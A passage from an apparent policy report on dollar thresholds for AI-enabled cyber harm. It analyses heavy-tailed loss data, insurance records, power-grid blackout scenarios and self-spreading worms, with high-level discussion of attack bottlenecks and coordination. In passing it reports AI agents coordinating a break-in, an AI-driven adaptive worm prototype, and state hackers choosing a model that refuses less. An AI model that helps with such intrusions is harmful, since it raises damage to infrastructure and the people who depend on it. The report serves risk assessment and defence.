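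Malavasi and colleagues found even heavier tails, with exponents typically estimated below 0.5 across most kinds of incident and most industries. They used the Hill estimator, a common method that divides each of the largest losses in a dataset by a cut-off just below them, then averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. The exponent is 1 divided by that average, so an average of 2 gives an exponent of 0.5. The estimate can change with the choice of cut-off, and there is no fully objective way to make that choice.

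*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) covers only events that hit several organisations at once. It finds that each tenfold increase in size makes an event five to seven times less likely, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.70 to 0.85. It measures size mainly by the number of victims, so the finding applies to dollar losses only if the two rise roughly together.

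Despite these estimates, the Pareto distribution may not hold for losses larger than any on record. One alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. Like the Pareto, it produces many small losses and a few huge ones, but its mean is always finite. The two are hard to tell apart in Cyentia's data, where the median loss is $603,000 and 5% of losses exceed $32 million. A Pareto curve through those two points has an exponent of 0.58 and an infinite mean. A lognormal curve through the same points has a mean of about $11 million, fairly close to the $14 million mean Cyentia recorded.

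The curves give similar estimates for ordinary losses but very different ones for catastrophes. Under the Pareto curve, about one recorded loss in 150 would exceed $1 billion, compared with one in 930 under the lognormal. For losses above $100 billion, the chances are about one in 2,100 under the Pareto and one in 3 million under the lognormal. Neither estimate is credible for a single company, since few companies have that much to lose, but the gap between them shows that ordinary incidents are a poor guide to the damage that most concerns OpenAI.

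In Verizon's data, the tail seems to get thinner as losses grow. Half of the recorded losses exceed $83,000, 10% exceed $920,000 and 2.5% exceed $5 million. The first two figures imply a power-law exponent of 0.67, and the last two imply 0.82. A lognormal distribution would produce this pattern, but so would insurance policies that cap payouts.

The average of past losses seems to be an unreliable guide to the average of future ones. Whether the true mean is infinite matters less, because any practical model needs a cap on losses anyway.

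### What a heavy tail does to a damage threshold

When losses have a heavy tail, the ceiling assumed for a single loss can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a developer's limit is $1 billion a year in added expected damage, and that losses follow the Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.65 and a minimum of $1 million. With a ceiling of $1 billion, the model would reach the limit by enabling about 33 extra successful attacks a year. With a ceiling of $100 billion, it would take only six or seven. The ceiling is therefore one of the most important numbers in the calculation for a developer to publish.

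*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* describes two ways to make the mean finite: cutting the distribution off at a chosen level, or replacing its tail with one that declines faster. Both are reasonable, but both add an assumption about the largest losses, where data are scarcest. An analyst could at least tie the cutoff to a real-world quantity, such as the yearly output of the companies that share a piece of software.

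A heavy tail also means that doubling the number of successful attacks can more than double the damage in a typical year, even though it only doubles expected damage. If the tail exponent is 0.65 and the ceiling on losses is very high, damage in a typical year rises by a factor of about 2.9, because more attacks bring more chances of a very large loss. A model that only increases the volume of attacks could therefore raise damage in a typical year by a larger factor than it raises expected damage.

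A threshold based on the chance of a large loss, instead of the average loss, does not depend on the ceiling. For example, a developer might require that its model add no more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack costing over $1 billion. That chance still depends heavily on the exponent. With a minimum loss of $1 million, about one successful attack in 90 would cost more than $1 billion at an exponent of 0.65, compared with one in 32,000 at 1.5.

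### What insurance records add and leave out

Insurance claims are more reliable than victims' memories in surveys because insurers check a loss before they pay for it. Insurers also track how much victims recover. The insurer Coalition recovered $21.8 million in stolen funds for its policyholders in 2025, according to its *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026).

Insurers also know how many customers made no claim, which public databases can't show. Coalition's policyholders made claims at a rate of 1.54% in 2025, with an average claim of $116,000, or about $1,800 per policyholder per year. GovAI's calculation from the British survey gave about $2,180 per business. The two figures may be close by chance, since the populations differ in country, size and willingness to buy insurance, but the similarity gives some support to GovAI's order of magnitude for ordinary losses.

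Claims are much less informative about extreme losses. A policyholder pays the first part of a loss, called the deductible or retention, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. With a $50,000 deductible and a $5 million limit, an insurer would pay nothing on a $20,000 loss, $1.95 million on a $2 million loss and $5 million on an $80 million loss. Its payments would total $6.95 million out of more than $82 million in losses, and the largest loss would look only about two and a half times as big as the middle one.

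Analysts can correct for part of this. Verizon adds the deductible back to each claim, but it drops claims that fell below the deductible and has no data on losses above the limit. Only about 0.7% of claims reached their limit, so the median is fairly reliable. The problem is worse for attacks and outages that spread through shared software. These make up 2% of Verizon's claims, and the largest 2.5% of them exceed $100 million, but Verizon notes that these amounts are coverage limits and the victims lost more.

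In NetDiligence's data, insurers covered 69% of the cost at smaller firms but only 27% at larger ones, where the largest losses occur. The data exclude the time a company's own staff spend on an incident and the loss of customers who leave afterwards.

Policies exclude some attacks. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its insurers' standalone cyber policies to exclude war and state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Insurers may still dispute which attacks qualify. In 2023, a New Jersey appeal court ruled that an older war exclusion did not let insurers refuse the drug company Merck's claim for losses from the NotPetya worm. But exclusions are most likely to apply to attacks by the most capable states, the OC5 groups on RAND's scale, so claims data will be least informative about the attackers who can do the most damage.

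Harm to outsiders is also hard to find in insurance claims. If thieves steal a shop's customer records and use them for fraud, the customers' losses may never appear in the shop's claim. An insurer may pay when a customer or supplier sues the policyholder, but many of those harmed never sue, and lawsuits take years. Liability costs appear in 6.4% of the claims Verizon studied.

### Economic and insured losses in three large events

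In February 2024, a ransomware attack shut down Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical payments. Its owner, UnitedHealth, told investors that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion that year. Hospitals, doctors and pharmacies also had losses. NetDiligence's report describes a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals in which 94% felt a financial impact, and a third of them had more than half their revenue disrupted. Much of that revenue was delayed, not lost, so counting all of it would overstate the damage. UnitedHealth reportedly carried its own cyber risk instead of buying insurance, which would leave most of the $3.1 billion out of insurers' records.

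In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The accident showed how much damage one piece of software can do when it fails on many computers at once. Parametrix, which insures against outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of that. One reason insurance would cover so little is that many policies start paying for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours.

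Insurers probably paid even less for the 2025 Jaguar Land Rover hack. The carmaker reportedly had no cyber policy in force, and a supplier's policy would not necessarily pay when a customer stops ordering parts.

| Event | Estimated economic loss | Whose losses | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3.1 billion | UnitedHealth only | Probably a small share of UnitedHealth's loss; some claims from healthcare providers |
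| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft | $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) | The carmaker and more than 5,000 other British organisations | Probably little |

Comparing a damage limit with insurance data requires allowing for the gap between insured and economic losses. Henderson and colleagues report that PCS, a company that tracks insured catastrophes, counts a cyber event as a catastrophe when insured losses worldwide reach $250 million. If insurance covers 10% to 20% of losses, as in the CrowdStrike estimate, that threshold corresponds to economic losses of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, which is much closer to California's $1 billion than to OpenAI's hundreds of billions.

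### Estimating events that have not happened

Insurers have to hold enough money for events worse than any they have seen, so they use catastrophe models. A cyber catastrophe model usually starts with many hypothetical events, such as a long failure at a cloud provider, and gives each a yearly probability. It then uses data on which companies depend on which suppliers to estimate which companies would stop operating and for how long. Finally, it converts the downtime and repairs into losses and applies the terms of each policy.

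The modeller simulates many possible years. If there are 10,000, the average of their total losses is the expected loss per year, and a loss at least as large as the 50th-worst total should occur about once in 200 years. European insurance rules use that one-in-200 standard to set how much capital an insurer must hold. AI developers could estimate the damage an AI model adds by running the simulation with and without its effect on the probabilities. But the results are only as reliable as those probabilities, which for unprecedented attacks come mostly from expert judgement.

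Lloyd's has also published scenarios that each estimate the cost of a single disaster. *Cloud Down* (2018), by Lloyd's and the modelling company AIR Worldwide, estimates that losing a leading cloud provider in the United States for three to six days would cause economic losses of $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion. Insurance would cover about a fifth of that. In 2023, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a cyberattack on a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion in output over five years, with a range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion depending on severity.

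The second estimate is more than 200 times the first, partly because it covers the whole world, a longer period and knock-on effects throughout the economy. Such scenarios show how a loss could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but a developer would still need to estimate how hard the attack is and how much a model would help before concluding that AI makes such a loss likely. Henderson and colleagues also note that losses in earlier studies of extreme scenarios ranged from 0.2% to 2% of GDP because the studies used different methods. A later study that applied one economic model to six extreme scenarios found losses of $0.7 billion to $35 billion.

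Henderson and colleagues extrapolated from smaller events to avoid inventing scenarios. They had an AI model read insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and group those with a common cause. This produced more than 150 events, which they ranked by number of victims, adjusting for how many claims they had from each year. Four known catastrophes, including Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike, ranked in the top ten, which suggests that the number of victims is a useful though rough guide to cost.

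One estimate, based on the pattern among these events, is that an event 100 times the size of the largest should happen about once in 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. That is a chance of about 0.5% a year and an expected loss of at least $0.5 billion a year. If AI doubled the chance, the expected loss would rise by at least another $0.5 billion a year, but such events would be too rare for anyone to confirm the change by waiting for them.

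The dollar range is probably too low, because it implies that the largest event of those five years cost $1 billion to $2.5 billion, less than UnitedHealth alone said it lost. Multiplying Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate for CrowdStrike by 100 would give $540 billion. More importantly, the range assumes that catastrophes follow the same pattern as small events. An event with 100 times as many victims might cost more than 100 times as much if companies could no longer turn to unaffected suppliers, or less if most victims were small.

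### Grading events by cost

Britain has a public scale for grading cyber events after they happen. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit that the insurance industry set up, began using it in February 2025. The Centre looks at events that affect several organisations and could cost Britain at least £100 million. A committee of experts assigns each a grade from 1 to 5, based on the estimated cost and the share of British organisations affected. The Centre treated the April 2025 attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op as one event costing £270 million to £440 million, and gave it a grade of 2. It gave the Jaguar Land Rover hack a 3.

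AI developers could borrow several features of this scale. The Centre decides in advance which costs count, includes lost output, and does not depend on the victim or a software company for the final figure. Several grades would also give more information than a single limit, and could separate models that OpenAI groups together under its top rating, Critical.

To turn the grades into a risk threshold, a developer would have to assign a probability to each one. It might accept an extra annual risk of 1 in 100 for a £100 million event, but only 1 in 10,000 for a £10 billion event. Both amount to £1 million a year in expected damage. A developer that considered one huge disaster worse than 100 smaller ones with the same total cost would set the second probability lower.

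The scale would need changes first. It covers only losses in Britain, so an event whose losses were spread thinly across many countries could get a low grade or none. A developer with a limit in the hundreds of billions would need more grades at the top. The Centre grades outages as well as attacks, and it does not estimate how much an AI model contributed. It also grades single events, so a year of AI-assisted fraud could cost more than the Jaguar Land Rover hack without receiving a grade.

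## A cyberattack on the power grid as the threshold scenario

Very few cyberattacks could plausibly cause $100 billion in damage. An attack that blacked out much of the United States for a week might be one of them. Matthew van der Merwe examined this scenario for GovAI in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026) and concluded that it makes a poor trigger for costly safeguards, largely because the attacker would have to coordinate so many operations. Grid attacks that cause $10 billion in damage appear much easier and may provide a more useful threshold.

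### Why frameworks name critical infrastructure

xAI, Microsoft and the EU Code of Practice all refer to critical infrastructure when they describe severe cyber harm. An attack on infrastructure can cost other people far more than it costs the owner, and electricity is the extreme case. Knake, in *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, points out that all 16 sectors the US government classes as critical rely on it. A failure of Britain's national transmission system could severely disrupt every other critical system, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, an entry in the national risk register that also rates the likelihood as low.

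The losses from the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline spread beyond the company. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* recounts how the attack led Colonial to shut its fuel lines. The pipeline normally carried about 2.5 million barrels a day, close to half the fuel used on the American East Coast, and it was shut for about five days. At the wholesale prices of the time, the fuel it would have carried was worth roughly $1 billion. The economic loss was smaller because most of that fuel eventually arrived, but drivers and airlines still bore costs that the $4.4 million ransom doesn't include.

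Naming "critical infrastructure" in a framework does not specify a level of damage, because the term covers both a village waterworks and a national grid.

### The size of a $100 billion blackout

Van der Merwe estimates that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about $143 per person per day without power. Other estimates of blackout costs are broadly similar.

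| Blackout | People affected | Estimated cost | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Merwe's scenario | 100 million for a week | $100 billion | $143 |
| Dragos and Brattle estimate | 100,000 customers for a day | Nearly $39 million | About $185 |
| Northeast blackout, 2003 | 50 million for up to four days | $4 billion–$10 billion | $20–$50 if all were out for four days; $80–$200 if the average was one day |
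| Lloyd's middle scenario, direct losses | 93 million, most for less than three weeks | $130 billion | About $180 |
| Lloyd's middle scenario, losses over five years | The same | $544 billion | About $765 |

Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack* reports the estimate by Dragos, a security company, and Brattle, a consultancy. It comes to $390 per customer per day. A customer is a home or business with a meter, and the United States has roughly one for every 2.1 people, so the estimate is about $185 per person per day. For the 2003 blackout, Knake gives the total cost and says that 50 million people lost power for four days. Many got it back within a day or two, so the higher range for the daily cost per person is closer to the truth.

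*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, models a cyberattack almost the same size as van der Merwe's. Malware damages 50 generators and causes a blackout across 15 states and Washington, DC. The three versions of the scenario cost $243 billion, $544 billion and about $1 trillion, depending on how severe the damage is and how long repairs take. Insurance claims could exceed $70 billion, according to Insurance Journal's summary of the report.

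In the middle version, half the power returns within three days and 90% within three weeks. If it returns steadily between those points, people spend an average of about 7.7 days without power. That makes about 710 million person-days, nearly the same as in van der Merwe's scenario. Direct losses, mainly damaged equipment and lost sales, are about $130 billion. The $544 billion also includes output the economy loses over the following five years.

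Van der Merwe's figure therefore looks reasonable for direct losses, though perhaps a little low. Prices have risen by about 40% since 2015, so the Lloyd's figure for direct losses would now be around $250 per person per day, and a blackout affecting 100 million people would reach $100 billion in only four days. Counting five years of lost output raises the figure much more, to $765 per person per day, and the same blackout would then reach $100 billion in less than a day and a half. Unless a developer says which losses its damage limit includes, the limit could refer to either length of blackout.

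Lloyd's had to assume that hackers could destroy generators, which experts dispute. American government engineers destroyed one by remote command in a 2007 test, but they had switched off its protective equipment beforehand. Grid operators might also replace the lost power from reserves within a day. The cost estimate could still be right for a blackout of that size, even if no attacker could cause one the way Lloyd's describes.

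### Comparison with the attacks in Ukraine

Hackers have caused blackouts, but only small ones. On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distributors and disconnected more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). The outages lasted one to six hours, according to LMU's *Ukraine Power Grid* (2026).

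Van der Merwe writes that a $100 billion attack would cause four orders of magnitude more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record, or about 10,000 times as much. The Ukrainian figures give a similar result:

(100 million ÷ 225,000) × (168 hours ÷ 3.5 hours) ≈ 444 × 48 ≈ 21,000

This calculation counts each Ukrainian customer as one person and uses the midpoint of the range for duration. If each customer represents 2.5 people, the ratio falls to about 8,500. Either way, the attack would have to reach hundreds of times as many people as the 2015 blackout and last dozens of times as long. Even at the American price of $143 per person per day, that blackout would have cost only about $12 million.

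Even this small blackout took a lot of work. The attackers began studying the networks about six months earlier and hit them within 30 minutes of one another, according to Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*. Operators restored power within hours by switching to manual control. In 2016, hackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. They also tried to disable equipment that protects power lines from damage, but their software didn't work properly.

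This history is one reason for scepticism about catastrophic scenarios. John Halstead of GovAI told Transformer that past damage from cyberattacks "just doesn't seem all that big" (*AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*). As of March 2026, the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, according to *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026). But when losses have a heavy tail, a decade of small losses is weak evidence against a rare, very large one. The Ukrainian record is more useful as evidence of how much effort an attack takes.

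### Coordination as the limiting factor

Van der Merwe considers two ways an attacker could cause $100 billion in damage. The attacker could physically damage equipment that is hard to replace. Alternatively, they could trigger a cascading blackout, in which one failure overloads the next part of the grid, and then keep the power from coming back. The main constraint on both is the capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than a single narrow technical bottleneck.

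To attack the grid, hackers have to breach several utilities and stay hidden at the first ones while they work on the last. The US grid has about 3,300 utilities, by Knake's count, and they don't all use the same equipment, so success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next. In the worm scenario, by contrast, Halstead and Righetti identified one rare kind of exploit as the hardest step.

To illustrate what this means for uplift with invented numbers, suppose an attack requires access to 100 targets and each takes 2.5 person-years of skilled work, for a total of 250 person-years. An OC5 state, with 1,000 people for several years, could easily supply that much work, but an OC4 group, with 100 people for a year, could not. A model that wrote perfect exploits might save only a tenth of the work, which would still leave too much for an OC4 group. If a model instead cut every task by 60%,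 the total would fall to 100 person-years, and the number of groups able to attempt the attack could grow from about five to dozens.

A developer could therefore learn little about this danger from a test of exploit writing. The developer would need to measure how much skilled labour a model saves over a long operation against many different networks, which is much harder.

### Why $10 billion may be the better trigger

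Van der Merwe argues against the $100 billion trigger because a threshold written specifically for a grid attack adds little, whether the attackers are low-skilled or among the most capable states. If a model let low-skilled attackers black out a third of the country, it would probably pose more serious risks in other domains too, so a developer should already have restricted it. The most capable states may be able to mount the attack without AI. Outside active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them, so it is unclear how making the attack easier would affect risk.

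The amount of disruption falls in proportion to the damage, if each person-day still costs $143:

| Damage | Person-days without power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 7 million | 1 million people for a week |
| $10 billion | 70 million | 10 million people for a week, or 70 million for a day |
| $100 billion | 700 million | 100 million people for a week |
| $200 billion | 1.4 billion | 200 million people for a week |

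The difficulty probably falls by more than this. Operators can usually reverse a cascading blackout within about a day unless equipment is damaged. An attacker aiming for $100 billion in damage has to stop them from restoring power for a week, whereas one aiming for $10 billion could succeed with a single very large blackout that operators soon fix. The accidental 2003 blackout cost up to $10 billion.

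Other estimates for attacks of this size are roughly consistent. Batteries International reports that the security company Gridlock estimated that a nationwide British outage would cost £2 billion to £10 billion, and an attack on the batteries supporting the Texas grid $12 billion to $65 billion. The British range is plausible, since at $143 per person, a one-day outage for 67 million people would cost about $9.6 billion.

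Some attackers may not want to cause even $10 billion in damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a state-level group that prepares to cut power to about 1 million customers of a large American utility during a future crisis. The group wants to inflict billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. At $390 per customer per day, the outage would cost $390 million a day. It would pass $2 billion on the sixth day but take almost four weeks to reach $10 billion. If fear of retaliation keeps attacks small, as van der Merwe's argument implies, a $10 billion threshold could miss the attacks that states are most willing to carry out.

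### Objections to dismissing the largest attack

AI could supply the coordination that attackers now lack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that AI programs could coordinate attacks on many targets at once and make them harder to trace. The break-in at Hugging Face provides some evidence for this. According to the Center for AI Safety, the roughly 700 agents involved divided the work into eight workstreams, and one agent assigned tasks to others to avoid duplication. Some agents also got in each other's way, and they were attacking one company rather than a hundred utilities. But if coordination is the main constraint on a grid attack, developers should monitor AI's ability to coordinate at least as closely as its ability to write exploits.

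Extra attacker capacity could also raise damage disproportionately. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) reports that, in a model of New York's grid during a heatwave, doubling the attacker's budget raised economic losses about tenfold, from $2 million to $21 million. These amounts are far below $100 billion, so the study is better evidence of how steeply losses rise than of how large they get. If AI acts like a bigger budget, an analyst who assumed proportional losses would underestimate the added damage.

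*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that terrorists and other small groups may fear retaliation less than states do. Van der Merwe's answer still applies to them, because a model that enabled such a group to cause $100 billion in damage with a cyberattack would be dangerous in many other ways.

Van der Merwe argues only that states hold back outside active conflict, so war is a more serious problem for the argument. Russia has attacked Ukraine's grid throughout its invasion, with missiles and drones as well as malware. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* found that the cyberattacks caused limited, short interruptions, while physical strikes brought the grid close to collapse. This suggests that large grid cyberattacks are hard even for a capable state at war. The evidence applies less to an enemy of the United States, which might find American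 power stations much easier to reach with software than with missiles.

Some states appear to be preparing for that possibility. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon broke into American infrastructure networks, including a small electricity utility's, so that it could disrupt them later, according to MRO's *Nation State Threats*. MRO, which oversees grid reliability in part of North America, also describes a coordinated Russian attack on 30 small generation sites that damaged some equipment beyond repair. Attackers have therefore already hit dozens of energy sites at once, though small ones are much easier to attack than the main parts of a national grid.

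AI can add substantially to the expected damage from a grid attack even if war is unlikely. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a war in which an enemy tries to black out the United States, and AI raises the chance that the attempt causes $100 billion in damage from 10% to 30%. AI then adds 2% × 20% × $100 billion, or $400 million, to expected damage each year. These percentages are invented, and AI might help a leading state much less.

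Dollar totals also leave out most of the harm to health. Hospitals have backup generators, but those need fuel, and people who depend on medical equipment at home may have no backup. Texas attributed 246 deaths to a February 2021 winter storm, when millions of homes lost power. The cold would have killed some of those people anyway, but the number is nearly five times California's limit of 50 deaths or serious injuries. American transport officials value preventing a death at more than $13 million, so 1,000 deaths would more than double the harm from a $10 billion blackout. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes death or grave injury to thousands of people. A long blackout in extreme weather might cause that well before losses reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

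Predictions of social collapse have less support. Johansmeyer (2025) compared past blackouts and found no significant civil unrest. But none of those blackouts affected 100 million people for a week, and the cost per day could rise as fuel and food run out.

### The 2026 attacks on power and water facilities

In July 2026, a cyberattack shut down a British power plant for four days. The government did not name the plant but described it as a "small-scale energy generator" (Zorz, 2026, *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days*). The energy minister, Michael Shanks, said that "nobody lost power" and did not comment on who was responsible, according to The Jerusalem Post. Press reports blamed hackers linked to Iran. The shutdown became public after Britain let the United States launch "defensive" operations against Iran from British bases (The Irish Times, 2026,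 *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant*).

The financial damage was probably small. If the plant had a capacity of 50 megawatts and would otherwise have sold all its output at £80 per megawatt-hour, four days offline would have cost it £384,000 in sales, plus repairs. Other generators made up the shortfall, so the loss to society was smaller.

The Center for AI Safety reports that hackers also attacked more than 100 American water facilities in July, including about 30 in Minnesota, but it gives no estimate of the cost. On 19 August, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that hackers, whom it did not identify, were using AI-generated code against equipment common in water systems, power generation and chemical plants. Experts told Axios that the group behind the British attack was reasonably likely to have carried out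 the American attacks too.

Nobody has published how the attackers got into the British plant, so it isn't publicly known whether AI helped them. CISA's warning shows that some attackers on American infrastructure used AI to write code, but it doesn't show that without AI they would have failed or attacked fewer sites.

AI could nevertheless make small targets more attractive. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that American wastewater systems used to be unappealing targets because each one serves few people and takes a lot of work to attack. If AI automates most of that work, an attacker can try many of them. If each successful attack cost a community $1 million, 100 attacks would cost $100 million and 1,000 would cost $1 billion. Those 1,000 attacks would hit about 2% of the country's roughly 50,000 community water systems. None of them would need an unusual exploit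 or a team like the one that attacked Ukraine.

Attackers may not need the most advanced models. Taiwanese researchers say that Chinese state hackers have used AI to more than double their number of attacks, mostly with the Chinese model DeepSeek, which is less capable than its leading rivals but cheaper and less likely to refuse. A capability threshold based on a $10 billion blackout would do little to prevent such attacks, because the models used in them could fall well below it.

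## Self-spreading malware as the threshold scenario

A worm needs much less coordination than an attack on a power grid, because it spreads on its own once someone releases it. One person could therefore cause damage that would otherwise take a large organisation to cause. Halstead and Righetti used worms in the most detailed published attempt to put a dollar figure on the damage from an AI ability. They estimate that if AI gave many lone hackers one rare skill, the first major worm would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage.

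### One rare skill

Some worms spread only when someone takes an action, such as opening an email attachment, while others spread on their own. Halstead and Righetti study worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on large numbers of computers. They call the hardest part an "elite exploit". It requires no action by the victim, lets an attacker run code remotely with administrator control, and works against software on more than 10 million machines.

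A 2017 leak provides the best evidence that such exploits are the bottleneck. In April of that year, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), including elite exploits. Four weeks later, North Korea used one of these exploits in the WannaCry worm, and in June Russia used two in NotPetya. WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worms since 2009 in a dataset by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer.

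Prices also suggest that elite exploits are the hard part of building self-spreading malware. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for one, while software that encrypts or wipes a victim's data sells for about $1,000. There are so many lone hackers that if they could write elite exploits, the price would collapse. Halstead and Righetti estimate that developing one costs $100,000 to $1 million, far beyond the $10,000 budget of an OC2 attacker.

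Many lone hackers would probably release a worm if they could. Between 1998 and 2005, individuals regularly released worms, and one of these, ILOVEYOU, infected about 50 million computers. Microsoft and other companies then improved email filters and security updates, and major worms by lone hackers stopped appearing.

Building a destructive worm is hard even with an elite exploit. After the leak, anyone could use the NSA's tools, but only states built highly destructive worms with them before most users had updated their computers. Even North Korea's worm, WannaCry, contained serious errors. Halstead and Righetti guess that it took between three and 25 person-months of work, not counting the exploit. A lone professional might manage the low end of that range but probably not the high end.

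Attackers may also be able to cause similar damage without an elite exploit. Expert reviewers suggested that they could combine several weaker exploits, or use worms that need some help from users. A capability threshold based on elite exploits could miss both. In June 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* described a laboratory prototype that uses AI to adapt as it spreads, which its creators kept inside an isolated virtual environment, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

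### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

Some published estimates of worm damage are far higher than any that Halstead and Righetti accept. Johansmeyer's dataset lists $65 billion for SoBig (2003) and $67 billion for MyDoom (2004). Many of the largest early figures come from mi2g, a security company that kept its model secret and stood to gain publicity from large numbers. Its data imply that damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of American organisations found a 1.6-fold rise in cybercrime costs. Johansmeyer also distrusts the figures, and chose the highest available partly to show that even they imply less risk than many people claim.

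Halstead and Righetti found only one academic estimate of the damage from NotPetya that had a published method. Crosignani and colleagues added up the losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Merck, and got $1.8 billion. They then compared these companies' customers with similar firms that NotPetya had not affected, and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits. The total is $9.1 billion in 2017 prices, or about $12 billion today.

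This total could be too high because some sales were only delayed and others went to competitors. It could also be too low because it leaves out Ukraine, which had about 75% of the infections. Adding Ukraine, adjusted for its lower incomes, raises the total to about $17 billion. A cruder estimate, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, is only $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti settle on roughly $10 billion. A former White House adviser had given the same figure without publishing a calculation.

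WannaCry's cost is even less certain. It infected about 230,000 computers. If each infection had cost about $17,000, as with NotPetya, the total would be $4 billion. Halstead and Righetti treat this as an upper bound because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. For their lower figure, $1 billion, they start from a study that found about £6 million in losses at English hospitals and specialist clinics, then scale this up to the whole National Health Service (NHS) and then to the world.

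They have little confidence in this scaling, and a footnote in their report gives good reason for doubt. If the NHS suffered in proportion to the rest of the world economy, published estimates of its losses imply a worldwide total of $4.4 billion to $68 billion. That is probably too high, since the NHS was one of the best-known victims and may have suffered more than most. But the $1 billion figure depends heavily on how unusual the NHS's losses were.

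Halstead and Righetti suggest that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms may have been the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. This is still plausible for NotPetya. But if WannaCry cost $1 billion, it was less damaging than either the Change Healthcare attack or the Jaguar Land Rover hack.

### How a worse worm could cost $100 billion

Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry contained a kill switch, which a researcher activated after seven hours. NotPetya's creators aimed it at Ukraine. Before either attack, Microsoft had also released an update that fixed the flaws the worms exploited, and many potential victims had installed it. The table lists four estimates of what a worst-case worm could cost.

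| Method | Estimated damage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps spreading at the same rate for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion–$3.9 trillion | Ignores defenders' response |
| The whole world loses 0.5% of GDP, as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion | Relies on a claim that nobody can verify |
| Owners replace 5% of the world's computers at $500 each | $50 billion | Leaves out lost output |
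| Lloyd's of London scenarios from 2019 | $85 billion–$193 billion | Parts of the calculation are unpublished |

Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion for the third method, but their inputs of 100 million computers at $500 each multiply to $50 billion. The 5% figure comes from a Ukrainian official's claim about the share of the country's computers that NotPetya had damaged beyond repair.

The first method gives such high results because the number of computers infected by WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours. Another 13 hours at that rate would have taken it from 230,000 machines to the roughly 400 million that could have been vulnerable. In practice, a worm slows down as it runs out of new computers to infect and as owners disconnect their machines. Damage also grows more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing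 the rest adds less damage.

The Lloyd's scenarios avoid some of these problems. They assume that a worm infects tens of millions of computers, not hundreds of millions, at a cost of about $2,700 each. But their worm arrives by email and needs someone to open a file, so a worm with an elite exploit might spread further. After weighing the four methods, Halstead and Righetti conclude that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya would have cost on the order of $100 billion in 2017.

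Security has improved since then. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and modern security software can detect unusual network activity even when the flaw behind it is new. Halstead and Righetti suggest a range of $10 billion to $150 billion in damage for a worm today, all of which is below OpenAI's "hundreds of billions of dollars".

The paper later uses $1 billion instead of $10 billion as the bottom of the range when it applies the risk model to the survey answers. With the top still at $150 billion, this lowers the midpoint on a logarithmic scale from about $39 billion to about $12 billion.

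### Combining capability, willingness and damage

The risk model covers attackers at each of RAND's five levels. For each level, Halstead and Righetti estimate the probability that its attackers could make a data-damaging worm and the probability that at least one of them would be willing to release it within a year. Multiplying the two gives p, the chance of an attack from that level. The expected damage from all five levels is:

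expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × loss per attack

The expression in square brackets is the chance that an attack comes from at least one level. The model counts only the first major worm of the year, because that worm might lead companies to improve their security or inspire other hackers to copy it, and both effects are hard to predict.

The table gives the authors' median estimates for a world without further AI progress. Multiplying across each row gives the last column.

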